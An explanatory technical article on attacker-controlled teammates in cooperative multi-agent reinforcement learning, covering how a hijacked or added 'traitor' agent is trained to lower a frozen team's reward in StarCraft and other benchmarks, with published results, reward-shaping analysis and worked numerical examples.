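# Attacker-controlled teammates in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

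## How cooperative teams are trained, and what it means to control one member

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. It may control one robot in a swarm, one set of traffic lights or one unit in a computer game. An agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Engineers usually train the team in a simulator and then deploy it with the policies frozen.

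Cooperative training assumes that every agent pursues the shared reward, but a fault or an intruder can break that assumption. In the most severe case, an attacker chooses every action of one team member, called the controlled member, while the others keep acting as they were trained to. Papers often call these other members the victims.

### The team's task and how it is learned

Researchers usually write the team's task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. Its parts are:

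- a set of n agents;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which pays the whole team one number at each step;
- an observation function, which determines the partial view oᵢ that each agent i receives;
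- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, or else a fixed number of steps.

Agent i acts on its own history hᵢ, the record of what it has observed and done so far, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The team wants the set of policies with the highest expected return:

J = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The problem is cooperative because the agents share a single reward, but it is also decentralised, since each agent acts on its own history. These separate histories mean that finding the best joint policy takes, in the worst case, time that is essentially doubly exponential in the size of the problem, so in practice teams use approximate solutions.

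Most methods rely on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use the simulator's full state and every agent's observations. Once deployed, each agent has only its own history of observations and actions, so it can react to a hostile teammate only through what it observes of that teammate and the effects of its actions.

*QMIX* (2018) introduced a method of the same name that learns action values. Each agent has a network that scores its available actions, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), and during training a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's return, Q_tot. The weights of the mixing network are never negative, so raising an agent's score can never lower the team's estimate. If each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the joint action therefore also has the highest Q_tot, and the team can discard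 the mixing network at deployment. However, the non-negative weights limit which team value functions QMIX can represent. Amato points out that the factorisation fails when the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same instant.

MAPPO adjusts the policies directly. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. PPO clips the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one so that no single update changes the policy much. MAPPO adds a central critic, a network used only during training that estimates the expected return from information about the whole team. The agents often share one policy network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) showed that this fairly simple method performs comparably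 to more specialised ones on four cooperative benchmarks.

### The test environments

Many of the attack experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles built from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of the team, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. A unit observes only what lies within a radius of nine and can shoot only within a radius of six. Teammates beyond the sight range disappear from its observation, and so do dead ones, so a unit cannot tell whether a missing teammate has died or an attacker has moved it out of sight.

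*Shapley Machine* (2025) describes the standard reward, which gives points for damage to the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for victory, with the total scaled to a maximum of 20. A team can lose every battle and still earn a fair part of the 20, so the reward and the win rate (the share of battles won) measure different things.

Each battle's name lists its units. In 2s3z, two stalkers and three zealots face an identical enemy. In 10m_vs_11m, ten marines face eleven. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots. *QSIM* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, rates 2s3z as easy and 3s5z_vs_3s6z as super-hard. The label 11m also appears in the attack literature. It is not on Samvelyan and colleagues' list, but by their naming convention it should mean eleven marines on each side.

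*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents each control part of one simulated robot's body. An attacker-controlled agent in this setting is something like a limb that works against the rest of the body.

In level-based foraging, agents collect food on a grid. One or more agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes the usual scoring, in which the agents' returns in a solved episode sum to one.

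### The attack as a learning problem

The attacker controls one member, k, while the other members, written −k, follow frozen policies π₋ₖ. At every step the attacker's policy chooses the action aₖ, the others choose a₋ₖ as usual, and the next state and the team's reward follow from the altered joint action. The attacker looks for the policy that minimizes J, in practice by training member k on the team's reward with its sign reversed. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack this way. Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may fail in any way, including maliciously.

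*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which started this line of research, argues that it is fair to hold the other members fixed. In safety-critical systems, engineers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults.

Freezing the other members' policies makes those members part of the environment from the attacker's point of view. In a one-step game, for example, two members each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The attacker controls one member, and the other's frozen policy chooses left nine times in ten. The team earns 0.9 on average if the attacker chooses left and 0.1 if it chooses right. The attacker would face the same problem if a slot machine with the same odds replaced the other member.

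The general argument repeats this at every step. Suppose first that everyone observes the full state and nobody needs a memory. Averaging over the frozen members' choices gives a new transition function and a new reward that depend on the attacker's action alone:

P̃(s′ | s, aₖ) = Σ π₋ₖ(a₋ₖ | s) · P(s′ | s, aₖ, a₋ₖ)

R̃(s, aₖ) = −Σ π₋ₖ(a₋ₖ | s) · R(s, aₖ, a₋ₖ)

where both sums run over all the joint actions a₋ₖ of the other members. These two functions define an ordinary Markov decision process with one decision-maker. Gleave and colleagues make the same move for two-player games, and Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to a cooperative team.

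Real team members have memory, usually a recurrent network. They can therefore behave differently at two moments with the same s, so the formula above fails. Including the other members' histories in the state fixes this. The enlarged state x = (s, h₋ₖ) contains everything the frozen policies use, so the probability of the next x depends only on the present x and aₖ. The argument depends on this detail, which the notation in the Byzantine paper omits.

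The attacker's member does not observe x, only its own partial view, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP. Amato describes the standard treatment, which is to take the agent's own history as the state so that any method for the fully observed case applies again. An attacker can therefore be trained with off-the-shelf reinforcement learning.

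A worst attack therefore also exists. If the numbers of observations, actions and steps are finite, member k has finitely many deterministic policies. Each gives the team an expected return, and one of them must give the lowest. Choosing at random among policies cannot lower the return further, because an average is never below its smallest term. For the discounted case without a fixed end, Li and colleagues rely on a 1965 result on POMDPs.

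Finding a damaging policy is harder than showing that one exists, however, because the number of deterministic policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the battle, and a learning algorithm samples only a tiny fraction of them. The damage measured in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on what a perfect attacker could do to the same team, and a team that survives one trained attacker may still lose to a better one.

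The reduction to a single-agent problem has limits. If the other members kept learning, P̃ would change while the attacker trained against it. If the attacker controlled two or more members, each acting on its own observations, it would face a Dec-POMDP, which is hard to solve, instead of a single-agent problem. Li and colleagues prove that a worst case still exists in that setting.

### Hijacked, added and occasionally altered members

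An attacker can gain a place in the team in different ways, which papers do not always distinguish. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) mentions two in adjacent sentences: hijacking an existing team member and joining a distributed system as a malicious participant.

When an attacker takes control of a team member, the team loses a useful member and gains a hostile one. In 2s3z, the remaining four units must fight five enemies and might well lose even if the controlled unit stood still, so some of the measured damage comes from losing that unit's help. The Byzantine paper allows for this by using a battle of four marines against three, so that if one marine is hostile, the other three still have an even fight. When the team starts with equal or smaller numbers, a sensible comparison is a controlled member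 that does nothing or acts at random.

When an attacker adds a member instead of hijacking one, the trained team stays complete, so any loss comes from the newcomer getting in the way, drawing fire or provoking bad reactions. Even a harmless newcomer might make the team perform worse, because the team never trained with an extra unit, so the right baseline is a team with a harmless newcomer. Results for hijacked and added members therefore have different baselines, and the size of a drop in one setting can't be compared directly with a drop in the other.

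In a third variant, the attacker alters a member's actions only occasionally, and the member's own policy acts the rest of the time. Li and colleagues mention this in the Byzantine paper as a straightforward extension, though their attacker controls the same member for a whole episode. Intermittent control is in principle a weaker attack than full control, but it may be harder to detect. It is weaker because, as long as the timing depends on what the member has observed, an attacker with full control can reproduce any intermittent attack by choosing the original policy's actions the rest of the time.

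All of these differ from an observation attack, in which the attacker falsifies what a member perceives but the member's trained policy still chooses its actions.

### What the attacker knows

The usual assumption is that the attacker has black-box access, meaning it can play against the other members but does not know their network weights or gradients. Gleave and colleagues let the attacker sample the frozen policy's actions without limit. In the minority-influence paper, Li and colleagues let the attacker use the full state and a reward signal during training, but in deployment the controlled member has only its own observation history, which mirrors how the team itself learned. They also do not let the attacker choose which member to control, and instead use the first agent in each environment.

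The term "black-box" can understate the attacker's resources. The attacker needs a simulator that contains the frozen team and time to play a great many episodes in it. An outsider who encounters a deployed robot swarm for the first time has neither. However, assuming that the attacker can't see the weights may underestimate the threat when all members share one policy network, as MAPPO teams often do, because anyone who captured one robot and read its memory would have the policy of every other robot.

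The team is in a weaker position than the attacker. In the Byzantine paper's formulation, the defenders may use any information in training, but once deployed they do not know which member, if any, is hostile. The paper models this uncertainty by giving each agent a hidden type, fixed at the start of an episode.

### From hostile opponents to hostile teammates

The idea of attacking through behaviour alone came from two-player contests. Gleave and colleagues took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. In each game, they kept one robot's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps. In one game, a runner must reach a finish line and a blocker must stop it. The trained blocker fell to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of the episodes, compared with 47% for a normal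 blocker.

The blocker won because its postures acted as misleading input to the runner's network, not because it blocked the runner. When the runner's view of the blocker was replaced with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of the time against the same blocker. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. Training the runner further against this blocker fixed the weakness, but a second round of the attack found a new one.

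Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because in a collaborative game even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A player who follows an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is guaranteed a minimum result whatever the opponent does, so a loss to a robot lying on the floor points to a defect in the loser's policy. A team has no comparable guarantee. If collecting a food item requires the combined levels of two agents and one refuses, the other cannot collect it, however well it plays. A fall in team reward is therefore evidence that the other members responded badly only if it exceeds an estimate of the loss that good players could not have avoided.

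The attacked policies were also trained differently. The runner had trained against opponents that tried to beat it, whereas members of a cooperative team have trained only with partners that helped. Nothing in that training rewards them for noticing that a partner has stopped helping, so such teams are probably easier to harm, and with simpler attacks.

A hostile teammate also works under fewer constraints than a hostile opponent. In the sumo game that Gleave and colleagues tested, the attacker lost at once if it fell, so it had to learn to kneel in a stable position. An attacker-controlled marine doesn't need to win. It can hide or die early and let the scripted enemy kill its teammates.

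Finally, there are several victims instead of one, and they respond to each other. If the controlled member draws one unit out of position, the units that relied on it may make mistakes too, or they may fill the gap and limit the damage. The outcome depends on the trained team as much as on the attacker, and the attacker can discover it only by playing.

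## Training the controlled member to minimise the team's reward

The most direct way to train a hostile member is to give it a reward of −R whenever the team earns R. Maximising its own total reward then minimises the team's.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for the standard reward in the StarCraft battles, which contains no penalty for losing units. A controlled member trained on the reverse of this reward therefore gains nothing directly when a teammate dies. The death increases its reward only later, because the dead teammate no longer does damage, and the learner has to discover that connection by trial and error.

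### Four ways of choosing a harmful action

Lin and colleagues compared reward reversal with three cheaper methods. Each method picks an action for the controlled unit at every step:

- **Random:** any action available at that moment.
- **Lowest own value:** the action with the lowest score Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) in the unit's own network.
- **Lowest team value:** the action that gives the lowest Q_tot when the attacker passes its score through QMIX's mixing network.
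- **Learned policy:** the action that a deep Q-network prefers after training on the reversed reward, while the other units keep their policies.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the total future reward that follows each action. After every step, the learning algorithm compares the estimate for the action just taken with a target,

y = −R + γ max Q(o′, a′)

where o′ is the controlled member's next observation and the maximum runs over its own next actions a′. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Because the reversed reward also determines which next action counts as best, the estimates take it for granted that the member will go on doing harm.

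An attacker has to read the unit's network to find the action with the lowest value for that unit. Finding the action with the lowest team value also requires the mixing network and the full state of the battle. The learned policy needs only black-box access.

In QMIX, picking the action with the lowest individual value should lead to almost the same behaviour as picking the one with the lowest team value, Q_tot. QMIX's mixing is monotonic, meaning that a higher value for one agent never lowers Q_tot, so the action with the lowest individual value also gives the lowest Q_tot, apart from ties.

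### Why QMIX's values mislead an attacker

QMIX learns Q_tot from a target of its own:

y = R + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′)

Here a′ is a joint action, so the maximum covers the whole team, including the member that the attacker will later control. For a harmful action, Q_tot therefore estimates what happens if that member makes one mistake and the whole team then plays as well as possible for the rest of the battle. But an attacker intends to keep doing harm at later steps. Lin and colleagues give this as a reason why an attacker can't simply use the value network to estimate the team's losses.

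To see the difference, suppose two robots carry boxes through a doorway for two steps, and the attacker controls one of them. In each step, the team earns 3 for the other robot's delivery and 2 for the controlled robot's. In the first step, the controlled robot can deliver its box, drop it (a penalty of 2 for the team), or stop in the doorway just after the other robot has gone through. In the second step, it can only work normally or stand still. If it stands still in the doorway, it blocks the other robot and the team earns nothing in that step. Rewards are not discounted.

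| First action | Reward in step 1 | Step 2 if it works | Step 2 if it stands still | Total if it works | Total if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the box | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Drop the box | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Stop in the doorway | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Dropping the box gives the team the lowest reward in the first step. It also gives the lowest total if the robot works normally afterwards, which is the total QMIX learns from its target. An attacker who minimises either number drops the box, stands still in the second step and leaves the team with 4. A DQN trained on the reversed reward would instead learn a value of −4 for dropping the box and −3 for stopping in the doorway. It would stop in the doorway, because that has the higher value, and leave the team with 3.

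QMIX's values for bad actions may also be inaccurate. The algorithm learns from recent games, and *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) notes that each joint action counts in proportion to how often the team took it. A competent team rarely chooses bad actions, so its networks have few examples of them to learn from.

The monotonic mixing adds another source of error. Rashid and colleagues describe a one-step game with three actions per player, in which the team earns 8 if both players choose the first action, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. The closest fit that an idealised QMIX can find gives −12 to every joint action containing the first action, including the one that earns 8. An attacker who relied on those values would always choose the first action, and the team would earn 8 if the other player chose it too. Another QMIX player would avoid it because of the same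 faulty values, so the team would earn −12 and the attack would succeed by luck.

Some evidence suggests that these errors matter in StarCraft. Lee and colleagues observed that attacks which minimise QMIX's values often make units move back and forth, which they attribute to unreliable values for non-optimal actions. However, they did not isolate the cause, and a short-sighted attacker might produce the same movement even with accurate values.

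### Results for one Stalker

Lin and colleagues tested the four methods on 2s3z. They trained a QMIX team, took control of one of its two Stalkers and played 500 games with each method.

| How the attacker chose actions | Average team reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest QMIX team value | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest own value | 10.52 | 1.00% |
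| Learned with a DQN | 9.39 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9% instead of 99.80%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. Lin and colleagues also trained a variant of the learned policy for use with falsified observations. When this variant controlled the team member directly, it did about as much damage as the original policy, and the team averaged a reward of 9.35 and won no games.

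The two value-based methods gave nearly the same result, as expected from the monotonic mixing. Their win rates correspond to about seven and five wins out of 500 games, a difference well within chance.

The learned policy did the most damage, but only modestly more than random play. It lowered the team's reward by 10.61 points, while random actions lowered it by 8.90, about 84% as much. The difference in win rate can only be small, because the team already wins just 3.4% of its games when the controlled member acts randomly. On a map where the team can still win often despite random play, planning ahead could matter much more, or just as little.

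The reward has more room to fall, but interpreting a drop requires knowing how the reward is scaled. In StarCraft II, a Stalker has 160 points of health and shield and a Zealot has 150, so the five enemies on 2s3z have 770 in total. The benchmark adds 50 points for the kills and 200 for victory, then scales the resulting 1,020 to 20. Losing the victory bonus, worth about 3.9 after scaling, accounts for more than a third of the drop from 20.00 to 9.39. The rest comes from doing less damage and killing fewer enemies.

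### The MARLSafe action test

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a second algorithm and map. Their test suite, MARLSafe, attacks a team through its observations, training rewards and actions. In the action test, the attacker controls the first agent, which they call the traitor, while the team plays against the game's hardest scripted opponent.

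Guo and colleagues introduce the traitor's reward as the negative of the team's, but the version they used in the experiments has extra terms. The traitor gains reward when its allies take damage or die and when the team loses the battle, and loses reward when enemies take damage or die and when the team wins. The total ranges from −20 to 20. Unlike the negated team reward, this version rewards the traitor as soon as a teammate takes damage, which probably makes learning easier. However, the traitor was not trained purely to minimise the team reward that the paper reports, and one that was might have pushed it lower.

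The traitor learns with a deep recurrent Q-network, a DQN with a memory of earlier observations. It sees neither the global state nor its teammates' observations. Memory helps it cope with this partial view and may also be needed to find the most damaging attack. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees the team's planned joint action and then replaces the compromised members' part of it. They proved that if the team's policy depends only on the time step and the current state, some attack without memory or randomness does as much damage as any other. They add that this can fail when the team has memory, as QMIX agents normally do.

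Guo and colleagues played 32 episodes for each test.

| Battle and algorithm | Win rate without attack | Win rate with traitor | Team reward with traitor | Enemies killed with traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.88% | 0% | 10.07 | 1.34 of 5 |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 11.59 | 2.13 of 5 |
| 11m, QMIX | 100% | 6.25% | 9.88 | 4.81 of 11 |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 10.53 | 6.31 of 11 |

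The QMIX result on 2s3z agrees well with that of Lin and colleagues, although a different group trained both the team and the attacker. The weakness is not limited to QMIX, since MAPPO also has it despite having no mixing network and not choosing actions by their values.

The 11m results are weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that QMIX withstands action attacks better than MAPPO. QMIX's win rate of 6.25% is two games out of 32, and the gap between that and MAPPO's zero wins could easily arise by chance. Even a team with a true win rate of 9% would lose all 32 games about one time in twenty. The other measures favour MAPPO, whose teams earned more reward and killed more enemies on both maps.

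Guo and colleagues made the 11m map by adding a marine to the team in 10m_vs_11m, so a team with one traitor still has ten loyal marines against eleven enemies. In the original battle, ten trained marines beat eleven almost every time. Guo and colleagues take this as strong proof that the traitor causes the defeat, not the smaller number of loyal units.

The comparison shows that ten marines can win, but the marines in the original battle had trained as a team of ten. The loyal marines on 11m had trained as part of a team of eleven, and they might also have lost if the eleventh had been missing rather than controlled by the attacker. Removing a marine from the team trained on 11m would test this.

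### A hostile unit compared with a missing one

Lee and colleagues provide that control for other maps. They trained ordinary QMIX teams, then disabled one randomly chosen unit and had the rest continue fighting. The win rate fell from 97.6% to 0% on 2s3z, and from 92.8% to 13.3% on 8m, which has eight marines on each side.

Removing one unit is enough to make an ordinary QMIX team lose every battle on 2s3z. In the older results on that map, a 0% win rate under a trained attacker is therefore weak evidence of how harmful the attacker's actions were.

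A team can, however, learn to win without one of its members. Lee and colleagues also trained a team under attacks that hid its members from each other and replaced some of their actions, and that team still won 81.7% of its battles on 2s3z with four units against five. Much of the loss in the earlier experiments was therefore due to how narrowly the teams were trained.

Larger teams give a hostile unit more chance to stand out. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included a directly controlled unit as a baseline for its own attack on observations. The same unit was controlled throughout. It was trained with the adversarial minority influence method, which also rewards the attacker for influencing the other members, so the results re-test direct control but not plain reward reversal.

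Under this attack, the win rate of QMIX teams fell from 100% to 17% on the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, where each side has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots. It fell from 100% to 25% on 8m, from 100% to 36% on bane_vs_bane, which has 24 units per side, and from 94% to 39% on 27m_vs_30m, where 27 marines face 30. The attack also worked outside StarCraft, leaving the teams with 5% and 16% of their wins in two football tasks.

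Three maps allow a rough comparison between a missing unit and a hostile one:

| Battle | Win rate with one unit missing | Win rate with one unit hostile | Source for the hostile unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 0% | 0% | Lin and colleagues |
| 8m | 13.3% | 25% | Chen and colleagues |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8% | 17% | Chen and colleagues |

The figures for a missing unit all come from Lee and colleagues, so each row compares teams trained by different research groups. With that caveat, 1c3s5z gives the best evidence that hostile actions do harm beyond the loss of a unit. An ordinary team there copes well with losing a random unit but collapses when an attacker controls one. If the controlled unit was the Colossus, part of the gap could come from losing the team's only unit of that type, since random removal usually takes a Stalker or a Zealot.

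On 8m, the teams did somewhat better with a hostile marine than with a missing one. This may be because a hostile marine still absorbs some enemy fire, but differences between the teams could equally explain it. Testing the same trained team with the same unit removed, idle, acting randomly and hostile in turn would settle the question on any of these maps.

Chen and colleagues also tested QMIX teams trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes the team during training to varied attackers that replace its actions. When an attacker directly controlled one member, these teams won 19% of their battles on 1c3s5z and 22% on 8m, about the same as the ordinary teams.

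### Partial control and other tasks

Intermittent control is also weaker in practice, at least with value-based attacks. Lee and colleagues tested two attacks that substitute low-value actions at selected moments. EGA learns which moments are critical, while Wolfpack attacks several units in turn. On 2s3z, ordinary QMIX teams still won 53.8% of their battles against EGA and 39.2% against Wolfpack, compared with the 1.00% that Lin and colleagues measured when an attacker made one Stalker take low-value actions for the whole battle.

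The widest test of attacked actions so far also uses partial control. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in robotic manipulation, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. When they attacked a single agent, it followed a mixture of 20% attacking policy and 80% its own policy. The attacking policy was random, short-sighted or learned, roughly like the methods Lin and colleagues compared.

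Teams trained with MADDPG withstood attacks on actions better than teams trained with MAPPO or the related algorithm HAPPO. MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this noise, which gives agents practice with teammates that deviate slightly from their intended actions. The results on 2s3z fit this explanation, because teams without such practice could not cope with a missing unit.

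They also found that a team's robustness to small disturbances of every agent poorly predicted its robustness to a larger disturbance of one agent. A developer who tests a team by adding a little noise to every agent may therefore miss its weakness to a single bad member. By the same reasoning, a good result against a 20% mixture may not hold when the attacker chooses every action.

Sun and Wang proved a related limit for a deployed team that sees its planned actions and their outcomes but not which actions an attacker replaced. They constructed two situations that produce identical records under the same attack, and showed that any learning method must keep falling short of the safest policy in at least one of them. Such a team therefore can't tell from its own record how it would perform under the worst attack, however long it has performed well under the one it faces.

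## Adding one or more traitors to a trained team

In most of the experiments above, the attacker took over a unit that the team relied on, so the results mix the harm done by a hostile unit with the loss of a useful one. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead added hostile units to a complete team. They trained teams of six or eight marines to beat an equal number of enemy marines and froze the policies. Then they added one, two or three more marines, which they call traitors, to the team's side.

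A traitor can't shoot its teammates, so it can affect them only by bumping into them or being seen by them. A collision can push a marine out of formation, and seeing a traitor in an unusual place may change what the others do. It is unclear how much of a traitor the others perceive, because the benchmark's standard observation has one slot per teammate, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they fitted an extra marine into networks trained without one.

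### Why the reversed reward teaches slowly

Chen and colleagues found that reversing the team's reward, the obvious way to train a traitor, is inefficient because traitors have trouble connecting their own moves with that reward. A collision may affect the reward only many steps later, and meanwhile the reward changes for many reasons unrelated to the traitor. A second traitor makes the problem worse, since each must also work out which of them caused a drop.

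CuDA2, short for Curiosity-Driven Adversarial Attack, therefore gives the traitors an extra reward as soon as the other members move into unfamiliar positions. The idea is that a frozen policy tends to choose badly in situations that were absent from its training, as happened with the simulated runner that lost to an opponent lying on the ground.

### Measuring unfamiliar positions

CuDA2 measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation (RND), a technique that rewards agents for exploring. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the states it encounters. It does this well for states like those it has practised on and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty:

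Φ(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

In CuDA2, the input is the x and y coordinates of the other members, twelve numbers for a team of six. Chen and colleagues left out health and shields because these run down in every battle whatever the traitor does and would only add noise, so Φ measures how unusual a formation is but not whether the team is losing.

Before the traitors start training, the predictor trains on battles in which they act at random. It learns the formations that random actions produce, so a traitor earns little reward for causing them. The predictor also keeps learning while the traitors train, so formations that become common stop counting as unfamiliar.

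This measure only approximates what the attacker wants to know. It shows how new a formation is to the predictor, which was trained on battles with traitors, whereas the marines' networks were trained on battles without them. A formation that random traitors often cause may therefore score as familiar but still confuse the marines.

### Rewarding the change in unfamiliarity

Adding Φ itself to the traitor's reward at every step would be risky. A traitor might then earn more by keeping its teammates in strange but harmless formations than by making them lose. CuDA2 instead rewards the change in Φ from one step to the next:

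Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

The traitor's full reward is −Rₜ + Fₜ, where Rₜ is the team's reward. This is potential-based reward shaping with potential Φ. Φ has a subscript because it changes over time as the predictor changes.

To see what the extra reward does to the traitor's total, write Φₜ for Φₜ(sₜ) and add up the discounted terms over a battle of T steps:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁

= (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + … + (γᵀΦ_T − γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T₋₁)

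= γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, so only the first and last potentials remain. Φ₀ depends on the starting formation, before the traitor has acted, so it lowers every policy's total by the same amount. If the last term is zero, shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

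In a task that never ends, the last term tends to zero if the potential is bounded, because γᵀ tends to zero. But a StarCraft battle ends, and the traitor's actions influence which state it ends in. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies this hidden dependence on the agent's actions as the reason shaping can change the best policy in such tasks. The potential that the agent receives on reaching any earlier state is subtracted at the next transition. No transition follows the final state, so the agent would keep the potential it received there.

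CuDA2 therefore sets the potential of the final state to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, a 2023 paper on learning from simplified models of a task, deliberately gives up the guarantee and leaves the final potentials as they are, to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

### A three-step example

Suppose a battle lasts three steps, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the starting formation has a potential of 1. The traitor can either collide with its teammates at once or wait and scatter them at the end. The team loses its third-step reward if the traitor collides early, but loses no reward if the traitor waits.

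| | Early collision | Late collision |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward in steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Potential at the start of steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Measured unfamiliarity of the final formation | 1 | 4 |
| Shaping reward in each step, final potential set to 0 | 1.7, −1.2, −2.0 | 0.8, −0.2, −2.0 |
| Traitor's total without shaping | −1.90 | −2.71 |
| Total with shaping, final potential set to 0 | −2.90 | −3.71 |
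| Total with shaping, final potential left as measured | −2.17 | −0.79 |

The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1.7 − 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.81 × 2.0 = −1 for the early collision and 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 × 2.0 = −1 for the late one. Shaping therefore lowers both returns by exactly the starting potential, and the early collision's return is still higher by 0.81.

If the final potential keeps its measured value, the traitor also receives 0.729 times that value. The late collision then looks better, although it did not harm the team.

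The example also shows how shaping can speed up learning. In the first step, the reversed team reward is −1 for both plans, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With shaping, the early collision earns 0.7 in that step and the other plan earns −0.2, so the traitor's reward differs between the plans two steps before the team's reward does. This earlier signal is useful only if unfamiliar formations lead to failure. If they don't, shaping rewards the wrong behavior and misleads the traitor until it has learned about the later steps.

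### Where the guarantee is weaker

The cancellation can still hold when the potential changes, but only if the value a step adds on arriving in a state is the same value the next step subtracts on leaving it (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

CuDA2's pseudocode does not quite meet this condition. It computes the shaping reward with the current predictor and then updates the predictor, so the next step subtracts a slightly different value for the same state. Because training tends to lower the prediction error, a small bonus for unfamiliar formations would remain. The effect is probably minor, since one update changes a network very little, and an implementation could avoid it by storing the value computed on arrival at each state.

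A second gap is that the theorem compares the total rewards that policies would earn but does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. CuDA2 learns repeatedly from past transitions stored in a buffer, where rewards computed with an old predictor are mixed with rewards computed with a newer one, so its learning target keeps changing. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when a potential depends on the learner's own data, as it does here, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes that data. It does not automatically carry over to the original task.

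When several traitors learn at once, the general result is that shaping preserves equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. CuDA2's traitors share one reward, so the telescoping sum also keeps their joint policies in the same order. They may still settle on a mediocre combination, with or without shaping.

If the guarantee holds even roughly, shaping can only bring the trained traitor closer to the best possible one in the time available; it can't make that best traitor more harmful. Any gain over plain reward reversal therefore suggests that training with plain reversal had not yet reached the worst attack.

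### Results with one, two and three traitors

Chen and colleagues compared CuDA2 with traitors that stood still, acted at random or learned from the reversed reward alone. A fair test of adding a unit needs a harmless one for comparison, and the traitor that stood still fills that role. The researchers ran every experiment five times and reported the results almost entirely as curves, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

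They first added one traitor to teams of six trained with QMIX, MAPPO or VDN. VDN (value-decomposition networks) is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the members' values instead of passing them through a mixing network. Training lasted about 2 million steps for QMIX and VDN and about 20 million for MAPPO. All three teams won nearly 100% of their battles before the traitor was added. CuDA2 lowered the win rate more than the other methods in all three cases, so its effect does not depend on one training method.

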